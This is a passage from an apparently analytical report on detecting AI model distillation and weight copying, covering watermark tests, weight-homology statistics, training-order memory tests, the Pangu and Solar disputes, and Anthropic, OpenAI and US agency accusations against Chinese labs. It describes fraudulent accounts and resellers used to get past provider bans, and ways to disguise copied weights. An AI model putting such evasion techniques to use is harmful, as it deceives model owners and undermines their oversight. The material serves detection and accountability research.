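where $\mathbb{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other. This is the rate at which $L$ would grow if the proxy's raw score for token $t$ increased. It serves as an estimate of how much a student would learn to favour green tokens by training on $t$. Working out the exact effect on all the proxy's weights would take too long, so the method assumes that changes in different tokens' scores matter about equally and don't affect one another.

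Suppose the proxy considers three next words, "so" with probability 0.6, "thus" with 0.3 and "hence" with 0.1, and that "so" and "hence" are green. Then $L$ is 0.7, and $\Delta_t$ is 0.18 for "so", −0.21 for "thus" and 0.03 for "hence". The teacher multiplies these values by a chosen strength, adds them to its own scores and picks the next word at random according to the new scores. It therefore raises the score of "so" six times as much as that of "hence", whereas the older scheme would raise both equally.

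To test a suspected student, the owner takes $n$ passages and works out the green list that follows each one. If the student's weights are public, the owner can read off the probability it gives to green tokens. Otherwise, the owner has the student produce one token after each passage and counts the green ones. A student that never learned from marked text should average close to $\gamma$. If the average is a higher number $g$, the probability of a result at least that high by luck is no more than

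$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and an average of 0.52, a test on 1,000 passages gives $p = 0.45$, which is no evidence. The same average over 10,000 passages gives $p \approx 0.0003$. So the owner can detect even a very faint preference if they can ask enough questions.

On a set of school mathematics problems, the new method gave a $p$ of 0.01 and the older one gave 0.09, with the teacher's answers equally accurate under both. The new method also did better on conversation and programming. A $p$ of 0.01 would still be weak evidence for accusing a named company, because at that threshold the test could be expected to flag up to one in 100 innocent models.

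The formula also assumes that the owner chose the key at random before the test. An owner that tried 1,000 keys on K3 after its release might find one that gave a very low $p$ by luck. It could avoid suspicion of this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the key in advance, as a developer can do with checkpoints. Even a fairly chosen key might put unusually many common words on its green lists. Models that were never trained on marked text tend to use much the same common words, so the test could wrongly flag all of them, far more often than the stated error rate suggests. The owner should therefore run the test on several such models.

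In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) build this kind of check into a method called PROSE. It marks how a model organises the concluding sentence of an answer, so the mark can survive rewording. The owner chooses a subject, such as mathematics or medical diagnosis, and a private set of sentence structures that suit it. Another model writes answers using these structures, and the owner fine-tunes its own model on them, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. To test a suspected copy later, the owner asks it 100 new questions on the subject and counts the conclusions that match the private structures.

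The researchers tested models without the mark and estimated that such models match by accident in at most 2.95 per cent of answers. They then set the threshold at more than 22 matches out of 100, so that an unmarked model would have no more than a one in 1,000 chance of passing it. The test identified the mark in all 57 combinations of marked model and test conditions, and it never flagged an unmarked model. A student also passed the threshold when only 5 per cent of its distillation data concerned the marked subject.

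A model's owner can also mark a few of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) train secretly chosen experts to prefer tokens on a green list. To test a suspicious text, the owner runs it through its own copy of the model to find where those experts would have been active, and checks the tokens that follow against the list. The method is meant mainly for stolen weights. On average it detected 92.5 per cent of marked texts, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. After distillation into a student model of a different design, it still detected 79 to 81 per cent.

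These results come from models much smaller than K3. Sun and colleagues tested PROSE only on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models that te Lintelo and colleagues marked include two that use about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters for each token, compared with K3's 104 billion. Moonshot's later training may be a bigger problem than size, because it could gradually erase a mark. In te Lintelo and colleagues' tests, 1,000 steps of further fine-tuning on a marked model reduced the detection rate to between 60 and 65 per cent. By contrast, researchers have tested style classifiers and questions about identity on full-sized commercial models.

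A company also has to mark its model's answers before it sends them out. If Anthropic didn't mark the Claude answers that Moonshot allegedly collected before February 2026, it can't mark them now. Kratsios didn't mention a mark when he accused Moonshot.

If a company found its mark in a rival's model, the rival might have picked it up by training on marked answers that customers had posted on the web. The company could reduce this doubt by using a separate key to mark the answers it sends to accounts it suspects of distillation. Finding that key's mark in the rival's model would suggest that the rival trained on answers from those accounts, unless their users had also published them.

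## What can a model's weights reveal?

Moonshot published K3's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so outsiders can examine them as well as the answers. Weights can show very clearly that one model was built from another. They are much less useful for detecting distillation, because a student model can learn a teacher's answers without ending up with similar weights.

### Why copied weights stay recognisable

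Much of a language model consists of hidden units, small calculators that each respond to some pattern in the text. Their order within a layer is arbitrary, so if a developer swaps units 5 and 812, along with all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. A layer of 1,000 units has more than $10^{2500}$ equivalent arrangements, and the random numbers at the start of training largely determine which one a model ends up with.

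A student model trained on a teacher's answers learns to behave like the teacher, but it develops its own arrangement of units because the answers don't show what each of the teacher's units did. A model that starts from a copy of the teacher's weights inherits the teacher's arrangement. Nothing in further training pushes the model away from it, because training changes weights in directions that reduce the model's errors, and rearranging the units leaves those errors unchanged. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) develop this argument mathematically in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*.

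They also trained four small models, using two random starts and two data sets. Models with the same start had clearly matching weights, but those with different starts had no significant match, even when they trained on the same data. Some patterns in their attention layers did look alike. *SeedPrints* (Tong et al.) similarly reports that the random start leaves a mark that lasts through large-scale pre-training and later adaptation.

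### A test of independence, step by step

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) base a statistical test on the arbitrary order of the units. The test tries to disprove the null hypothesis that the two models started from independently chosen random weights. For two models with the same architecture, it works as follows.

1. Take the same layer from both models. Each of its $h$ hidden units has a row of weights.
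2. Compare every row from the first model with every row from the second, using cosine similarity. This is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated rows.
3. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Call the partner of unit $i$ unit $\pi(i)$.
4. Measure how well the pairing agrees with the units' original numbering:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

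5. Convert $r$ into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the null hypothesis is true. Then combine the p-values from all the layers into one.

$r$ is close to 1 if the model was copied, because unit 5 usually pairs with unit 5, and close to 0 if the model is independent, because unit 5 is then equally likely to pair with any unit. A layer has so many units that even a small $r$ is statistically significant. With 10,000 units, an $r$ of 0.05 has a p-value of about three in ten million.

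The investigator chooses the test's false-positive rate. At a threshold of 1 per cent, the test flags 1 per cent of pairs of independently trained models, whatever data they were trained on. Style classifiers offer no such guarantee. The guarantee holds if the training method for at least one of the two models treated all hidden units alike, as the usual methods do. A developer that knows how it trained its own model can therefore test a rival's model without trusting the rival.

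Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 and how much each model's predictions differ from Llama 2's.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Derived from it? | Difference in predictions (log scale, higher means more different) | p-value from weights |
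|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$ or less |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$ or less |

The two derived models' predictions differ more from Llama 2's than the two independent models' do, so comparing predictions would mislead an investigator here. Comparing weights easily separates the derived models from the independent ones, even though Llemma's ancestry includes 750 billion tokens of training after Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

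Two independent models with the same architecture and training data are a harder case. Zhu and colleagues trained such a pair, varying only the random starting weights and the data order, and applied four versions of the test at four points in training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not unusual for that many tests.

### Attempts to disguise a copy

A developer can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units of a copied model after training, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version. Many models have two sets of weights in each layer, called the gate and up projections. A developer must shuffle the units of both in the same way to keep the model's answers unchanged. The second version pairs the two models' units once by their gate outputs and once by their up outputs, then checks whether the two pairings agree, as they still do when one model is a shuffled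 copy of the other.

This version has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 pairs of independent models its results were spread roughly as valid p-values should be. It still detected a relative of Llama 2 when the researchers replaced any one of the relative's 32 feed-forward layers (which contain these units) with a wider one trained from scratch. It can also show which parts of a model were copied. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

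Changing the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, doesn't hide a copy for long either. Zhang and Goldstein's test compares two models' embedding tables, which hold $n$ numbers for each token. Using the tokens that both models share, it calculates the rotation that best aligns one table with the other. It then gives a score $c$ for how closely this rotation resembles a simple reordering of the $n$ columns, with a p-value of about

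$$p \approx n!\,e^{-c^2/2}$$

The factor $n!$ allows for the number of possible reorderings.

To test this, researchers took a small Qwen model with $n = 896$, discarded its embedding table and trained a blank one for a different tokeniser. A score is evidence only if it exceeds about 102. The score was 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens of training, 180 after 3.3 billion and 326 after 12 billion, which gave a final p-value of $10^{-20806}$. The copied layers were still set up for inputs in the old arrangement, so the new table presumably had to match it.

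A p-value that small excludes coincidence, but not mistakes outside the formula, such as a mislabelled file.

### Testing for memory of the training order

A second kind of test doesn't need the suspect's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on models' tendency to remember text from late in training better than text from early on. A palimpsest is a manuscript page that has been erased and written over, with faint traces of the older writing left behind. Later training text similarly overwrites part of what a model remembers of earlier text.

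The owner of the original model takes a sample of its training texts and notes when the model saw each one. It then asks how probable the suspect model finds each text. The test statistic is the rank correlation between those two lists:

$$\phi = \rho\big(\log P_{\text{suspect}}(\text{text}),\ \text{position in training}\big)$$

If the suspect model assigns higher probability to texts from later in the original model's training than to earlier ones, it probably descends from the original. Developers shuffle their training data, so an independent model should show no such trend even if it trained on the same texts. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the original's owner can make the test more sensitive by subtracting an unrelated reference model's log-probabilities from the suspect's.

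The correlations are small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, so the owner needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.01 across 10,000 texts has a p-value of about 0.16, which is no evidence. The same correlation across a million texts has a p-value below $10^{-22}$. Kuditipudi and colleagues used up to a million sequences of 64 tokens to test five families of original models.

They then tested more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned from openly documented originals. The p-value was $10^{-8}$ or lower in all but six cases. The three Pythia models with the weakest results had lost the traces of their origin along with much of their ability to predict ordinary text. The test also revealed a probable labelling mistake. A widely used research model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, was supposedly trained on data with the duplicates removed, but had apparently been trained on the version that still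 contained them.

The main obstacle is that usually only the owner knows the training order. The owner also needs the suspect model's probabilities, or enough of its answers to estimate them.

The test is harder if the owner has only text that the suspect model has already produced. One approach looks for eight-token phrases from the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens of the suspect's text. Another repeats the last part of the original model's training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the suspect's text fits the original better than the retrained copies. This took only 320 tokens for very small models, but it stopped working once the suspect's developer had fine-tuned it on as little as 1 per cent of the original amount of data.

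### Tests that need only answers to questions

Other researchers have looked for methods that need neither weights nor training records. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes one that is close to the exam-copying method of comparing mistakes. The method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps 40 that the original model gets wrong. For each one, the original must confidently choose the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. The investigator then counts how often the suspect model chooses the same wrong answers.

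Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs when the researchers set it to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated ones. The best of four older methods detected 19.4 per cent, largely because differences in the format of the questions made the older methods less accurate. When every model received the questions in the same plain format, the best older method detected 81.6 per cent and Stemma 89.8 per cent.

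Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate is high when an investigator compares a suspect model with many possible ancestors. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 unrelated models is about 40 per cent.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for identifying a model's probable ancestors among many candidates. The method gives the suspect and all the candidates the same prompts, then tests whether the candidate most similar to the suspect is more similar than chance would explain. If so, it adds that candidate to a set of probable ancestors and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate passes. When there were 50 candidates, two of them real ancestors, the set contained both ancestors in 96 per cent of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

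This method guarantees that it will miss a true ancestor no more often than a rate the investigator chooses, such as 5 per cent. It gives less protection against wrongly identifying an unrelated model as an ancestor, because it assumes that all unrelated candidates are about equally similar to the suspect. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant.

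Both methods have also been tested only on models of limited size, up to 14 billion parameters by Zhang and colleagues and up to 3 billion by Qiu and colleagues. Stemma's figures are based on the assumption that nobody tried to evade it, but a developer could train a model to answer that kind of question differently. Stemma also counts some distilled models as relatives, so a positive result wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone copied weights. Zhang and colleagues warn against using it as the sole basis for an accusation.

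### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei is a private Chinese company, and the state is not known to have told it to build a particular language model, but its Ascend chips are important to China's effort to do without Nvidia. A strong model trained entirely on Ascend chips would help show that they work. Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

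Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. In its paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the group accused Huawei of upcycling, or expanding an existing model into a larger one and continuing to train it. Huawei could lawfully have built on Qwen if it followed the licence. The dispute was over whether Huawei had told the truth about training Pangu from scratch.

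Each attention layer has four large tables of weights, called the query, key, value and output matrices. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which measures how widely they are spread. For each type of matrix, they plotted this number from the first layer to the last and correlated Pangu's curve with Qwen's. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

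They also checked known cases. Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller model, had curves very similar to that model's. The feed-forward layers of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also looked alike.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. It said it had developed Pangu itself and trained it from scratch on Ascend hardware, and had not continued training another company's model (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). By then, people had also noticed an Alibaba copyright line in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code and marked it as the licences require (zhangxinyue, 2025, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*). The copyright line shows that Huawei reused some of the Qwen team's code, but code for running a model is separate from its weights. The GitHub analysis was later deleted.

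Commenters objected that standard deviations aren't enough to establish that two models are related. This is a serious problem because the method reduces each matrix of millions of weights to a single number, and two matrices can have the same standard deviation without sharing a single weight. The correlation is then computed from only a few dozen numbers per curve, and smooth curves correlate easily. For example, the numbers from 1 to 48 and their squares have a correlation of about 0.97.

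Similar architecture and training could also produce similar curves. Yoon and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.9 within the Qwen family, and consider the variation there normal for models that share a training method. If Huawei used an architecture and data like Alibaba's, Pangu might have resembled Qwen without any copied weights. In Zhang and Goldstein's experiment, models with unrelated weights developed similar attention patterns when trained on the same data.

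The statistic still has some value despite this objection. Zhang and Goldstein tested Yoon and colleagues' method on a benchmark of model pairs with known histories, and it detected 99.2 per cent of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The benchmark lacks some kinds of derivation that matter here, including expanding a small model into a larger one. The result also depends on choosing a suitable threshold, and Yoon and colleagues gave no false-positive rate for their finding about Pangu.

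The evidence therefore justifies suspicion, but not the group's confident accusation of fabrication. A test that matches individual weights or embeddings would be more convincing, and would be possible even though Pangu uses a different tokeniser. Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models, including Pangu, which they list as "of unclear origin".

### South Korea's programme for independent models

In January 2026, critics challenged entries in South Korea's state-funded AI programme, for which SK Telecom had built A.X K1. One claim was that Upstage, a private company, had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai).

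The claim relied on high cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation layers. These layers keep the signals inside a model within a workable range by multiplying each channel by a scale value. Developers usually set every scale value to 1 before training, and training tends to leave them positive. Two lists of positive numbers tend to point in broadly the same direction, so they have high cosine similarity even if the models are unrelated.

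If the scale values in both models have an average of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$, and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

For normalisation layers whose weights have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives a similarity of 0.99 even if the models are unrelated. Ordinary weights have an average close to 0, so the formula gives unrelated models a similarity close to 0. A similarity of 0.99 in most of a model's weights would therefore be overwhelming evidence that two models are related, but it is almost meaningless in the normalisation layers.

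An investigator can easily avoid this mistake in two ways. The first is to subtract each list's average before comparing them, which brings the similarity of unrelated lists down to about 0. The second, which follows the logic of Zhu and colleagues' test, is to shuffle one model's channels and compare again. If the similarity stays at 0.99, it doesn't depend on which channel is which, so it isn't a sign of copying.

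Upstage answered with its training records, which can indicate whether a model started from random weights. A model with random weights gives roughly equal probability to each of its $V$ possible tokens, so its average error, measured as $-\log p$ of the correct token, starts near $\log V$, or about 12 for a vocabulary of 150,000. A model that starts from trained weights normally has a much lower initial error.

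An accused company could still invent a log. A developer that copied every layer but started with a blank embedding table would also begin with a high error, though the error would then fall unusually fast. Early checkpoints are better evidence than a log because outsiders can run them and compare their weights with GLM's. Any inherited similarity should be strongest early in training.

Upstage openly built an earlier model, SOLAR-10.7B, from the French model Mistral 7B, so it shows what real reuse looks like. Using only the weights, Zhang and Goldstein worked out that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24, with the middle layers appearing twice. A similarity score for normalisation layers gives far less detail.

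The challenge to Naver, another private company in the programme, was a separate issue because it concerned actual reuse of one component. To convert images into a form its language model could process, Naver used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. This reuse can be established without subtle statistics, so the question is how much independence the programme should require.

### Help that weight tests can't detect

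Zhu and colleagues explicitly treat a model distilled from another's outputs as independent if it started from its own random weights. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, so a finding that K3's weights were unrelated to Claude's wouldn't contradict him. Only a mark that survives distillation, or some other trace in K3's behaviour, could link K3 to Claude.

Comparing weights also can't reveal copied methods, because a developer that learned a rival's architecture, data recipe or training schedule could use them to train a new model from random weights. Zhang and Goldstein found no significant match between the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. This is good evidence that Moonshot didn't build K2 on DeepSeek's weights, but it doesn't show how much Moonshot learned from DeepSeek's papers.

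Outsiders also can't compare K3's weights with Claude's, because Anthropic keeps Claude's secret. Anthropic could make the comparison itself, or test K3 using its record of the order in which Claude saw its training data. Either test could help detect stolen weights, but the public would have to trust Anthropic's account of the result. As a partial remedy, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer disclose the order in which its model saw some harmless part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles. If Anthropic did this, outsiders could run the memory test on K3 themselves.

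## What can providers' access records and government accusations establish?

A company that sells access to a closed model, as Anthropic does with Claude, keeps records of the requests it receives. These records can show that somebody collected the model's answers on a large scale, even if a rival model trained on those answers shows no trace of them. Most of the public accusations against Chinese developers appear to be based on such records. The accusers have published totals and descriptions, but outsiders can't inspect the records.

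### What a provider sees

A request to Claude comes from an account with registration details and usually a payment method. It arrives from an internet address at a particular time, with metadata such as the name of the program that sent it. The provider also handles the prompt and the answer.

A single request rarely looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to back its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many ordinary customers write prompts like that, but the prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

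Each account can look ordinary too. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign in which almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts had more than 28.8 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). That is about seven exchanges a second in total, but only about 26 a day for each account, which one programmer could easily reach.

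A provider therefore looks for links between accounts. Anthropic noticed that some accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs, including nonstop use and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once. These signs suggest an organised, automated operation, but they don't identify the company behind it.

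To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared IP addresses, request metadata and the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. This evidence can be strong, especially when the metadata leads to a particular person, but it only connects the person or company to the queries. The provider can't see what the developer then does with the answers on its own computers.

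Resellers make it harder to identify the people behind the queries. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so resellers supply it through a grey market. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes services that charge Chinese users 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Some of the accounts in Anthropic's totals may therefore have served students and programmers as well as AI developers.

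Resellers can also hide a developer completely. Lawfare reports that some resellers sell Chinese model makers logs of their customers' requests and the model's answers. A developer that bought such logs would have Claude's answers without sending Claude a prompt, and Anthropic's records would show only the reseller's customers.

### OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek

The first prominent accusation came in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's app became the most popular free iPhone download. OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. A ban shows that the provider suspected an account's user, but not who that user was.

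OpenAI went further in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, Taipei Times (2026) reports. According to FDD (2026), an American policy institute, OpenAI also used the memo to accuse DeepSeek employees of getting around its restrictions through third-party routers. This is more specific than the 2025 claim because it concerns DeepSeek's own staff.

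FDD calls the memo new evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* said less than two weeks later that OpenAI had still not explained its accusations in detail. The reported passages describe what OpenAI says it detected but don't give the number of accounts or exchanges, which readers would need to judge the scale.

### Anthropic's figures

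Anthropic published such numbers on 23 February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewritten answers on politically sensitive subjects | Metadata led to specific researchers |
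| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer control, image understanding | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and servers, with timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about 1 per cent of the total. MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths.

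Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions. It wrote that it was publishing the post to make the evidence available, but the post contains no account records, sample metadata or dates for individual requests, and its sample prompt only approximates the real ones. Readers therefore can't check from the post whether the users worked at Moonshot, though an independent auditor who saw the metadata probably could.

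Anthropic then accused Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. It attributed the 28.8 million exchanges to operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, which could include contractors as well as staff. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

In September, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, names Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai) and Xiaomi among them. It reports 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba campaign, which would be about three quarters of Anthropic's reported total of nearly 200 million. The Alibaba figure is five times the one from June. A longer period, better detection or more querying could each explain some of the increase.

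According to the same summary, Anthropic alleged the use of fake accounts, stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys. It also alleged that some laboratories silently passed their customers' requests to Claude. If so, part of the traffic came from people who thought they were using a Chinese model. The laboratories could have kept Claude's answers for training, but they might also have wanted to give customers better answers than their own models could.

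### Testing and ordinary use

Because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, an engineer there who wants help with everyday programming has to break the same rules as one collecting training data. A fraudulent account is therefore evidence of a breach of terms, but not necessarily of distillation.

American security agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for the everyday work of writing, analysing and refining its own software. Such tools send many requests per task. If 500 engineers each generated 200 exchanges a day, they would reach 13 million in 130 days, so even MiniMax's total doesn't by itself show what the exchanges were for.

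Testing can also produce large numbers of exchanges. A developer that asked three versions of Claude 10,000 test questions five times each would generate 150,000 exchanges, the minimum number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

Anthropic gives some weight to how quickly MiniMax switched models. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company would do this if it wanted to train its own model on the outputs of the best one available, but programmers who use Claude for work also tend to switch to the newest version as soon as it comes out.

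The content of the prompts is better evidence of their purpose. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. A programmer with a working answer has little reason to ask for this thousands of times, but an AI developer could use the results to teach its own model to reason. Other prompts produced censorship-safe versions of answers about dissidents and party leaders, which also look like training material. Requests to grade answers are more ambiguous, because developers use models as judges in both ordinary testing and reinforcement learning.

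If Anthropic describes the prompts accurately, training is the most plausible purpose of at least some of the traffic. The amount is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't divide each company's total by purpose. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges, for example, could include a great deal of testing and programming along with the attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning that Anthropic reports.

The records don't show which model was trained on the answers either. Anthropic came closest to establishing this with MiniMax, because it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could see the queries and, later, the released model, but not which answers MiniMax used.

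### The government's advisory

The US government took up the issue in April 2026, when Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors, mostly Chinese, of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. Its cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations to target China's DeepSeek*. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February.

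On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a much more detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They listed the American models each company had allegedly used and the skills it wanted. They also repeated the claim that Moonshot had used Fable to train K3, describing the amount of data only as "significant".

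Some of the lists have obvious problems. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of the 12 is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about seven months after R1 and eight after V3. Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 also came out after R1. DeepSeek could have used these four models for later versions of R1 and V3, which may be what the agencies meant. But judging by the release dates, none of the four can have contributed to the models that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

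The list for Moonshot has 18 entries. One, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without an OpenAI account. Another, Nano Banana, is Google's nickname for an image model that the list also includes under its formal name. These small errors don't undermine the central claim that the companies queried American models, but they suggest the agencies didn't check each entry closely. A model's presence on a list is therefore weak evidence about any particular product.

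The advisory also can't be treated as fully independent confirmation of Anthropic's earlier claims. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes several details in it that match Anthropic's February post, including MiniMax's switch within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning. The government had also arranged to receive this kind of information. The April memo called for more sharing between companies and agencies, according to an analysis published by Fudan University, and a presidential memorandum in June required agencies to form partnerships with AI companies.

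The agencies evidently had sources besides Anthropic, because their lists cover models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose traffic Anthropic can't see. SecureWorld also describes an account of how StepFun pooled its employees' subscriptions. This information might have come from the other providers, from intelligence or from both. If several companies separately recognised Moonshot in their own records, the case against it would be considerably stronger than Anthropic's alone. An outsider can't tell how much of the overlap comes from separate observations and how much repeats one company's report.

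### Whether distillation is the core of these companies' strategy

The agencies claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop AI. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

An elaborate system is some evidence of how much the companies valued the answers, since they would be unlikely to build one for something they hardly needed. But some of the effort went into getting past bans, and a company that American providers exclude needs workarounds for any heavy use of their models, including programming and testing.

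Scale is a weaker basis for calling distillation the core of a company's strategy, because that judgment also requires knowing what else the company does. Billions of tokens from American models could be most of a developer's post-training data or a small part of it, and a provider's records cover only the tokens it supplied. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures by Anthropic and the agencies don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

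The agencies also make the claim about all six companies. But Anthropic's February figures for DeepSeek's and MiniMax's queries to Claude differ by a factor of more than 80, so the two companies may well have depended on it to different degrees.

The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it excludes the true cost of the data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had already disclosed that the figure left out research on data, so the criticism would be stronger with an estimate of what the missing data cost. SecureWorld notes that the agencies cite DeepSeek's own report and offer no independent accounting.

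### Whether the Chinese government was aware

According to the advisory, the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction or coordination in the document and treats the claim of government awareness as an inference. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* overstates the agencies' claim by describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged".

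American intelligence agencies define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the authors used the word in that sense, they saw a 20 to 45 per cent chance that they were wrong.

The claim is almost certainly true in the weak sense that Chinese officials knew of the allegation. OpenAI had publicly accused DeepSeek by early 2025. Reuters reported that US Commerce Department officials raised the collection of American models' output with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026.

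The advisory doesn't establish that officials knew about the fraudulent accounts while the campaigns were running, or asked for them. Either would be much more significant. A government that orders a private company's breach of contract has a much closer link to the resulting model than one that tolerates it.

### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

In July 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

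The delay makes the accusation a little more credible, because OpenAI could have made it when suspicion of Moonshot was highest but didn't. It may have spent the following weeks searching its records. But the political climate had also changed by the time OpenAI made the accusation, three weeks after the agencies' advisory. OpenAI linked only part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, and Ruberry's report doesn't include the number of accounts or exchanges, so the accusation is harder to assess than the ones Anthropic made in February.

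### China's replies

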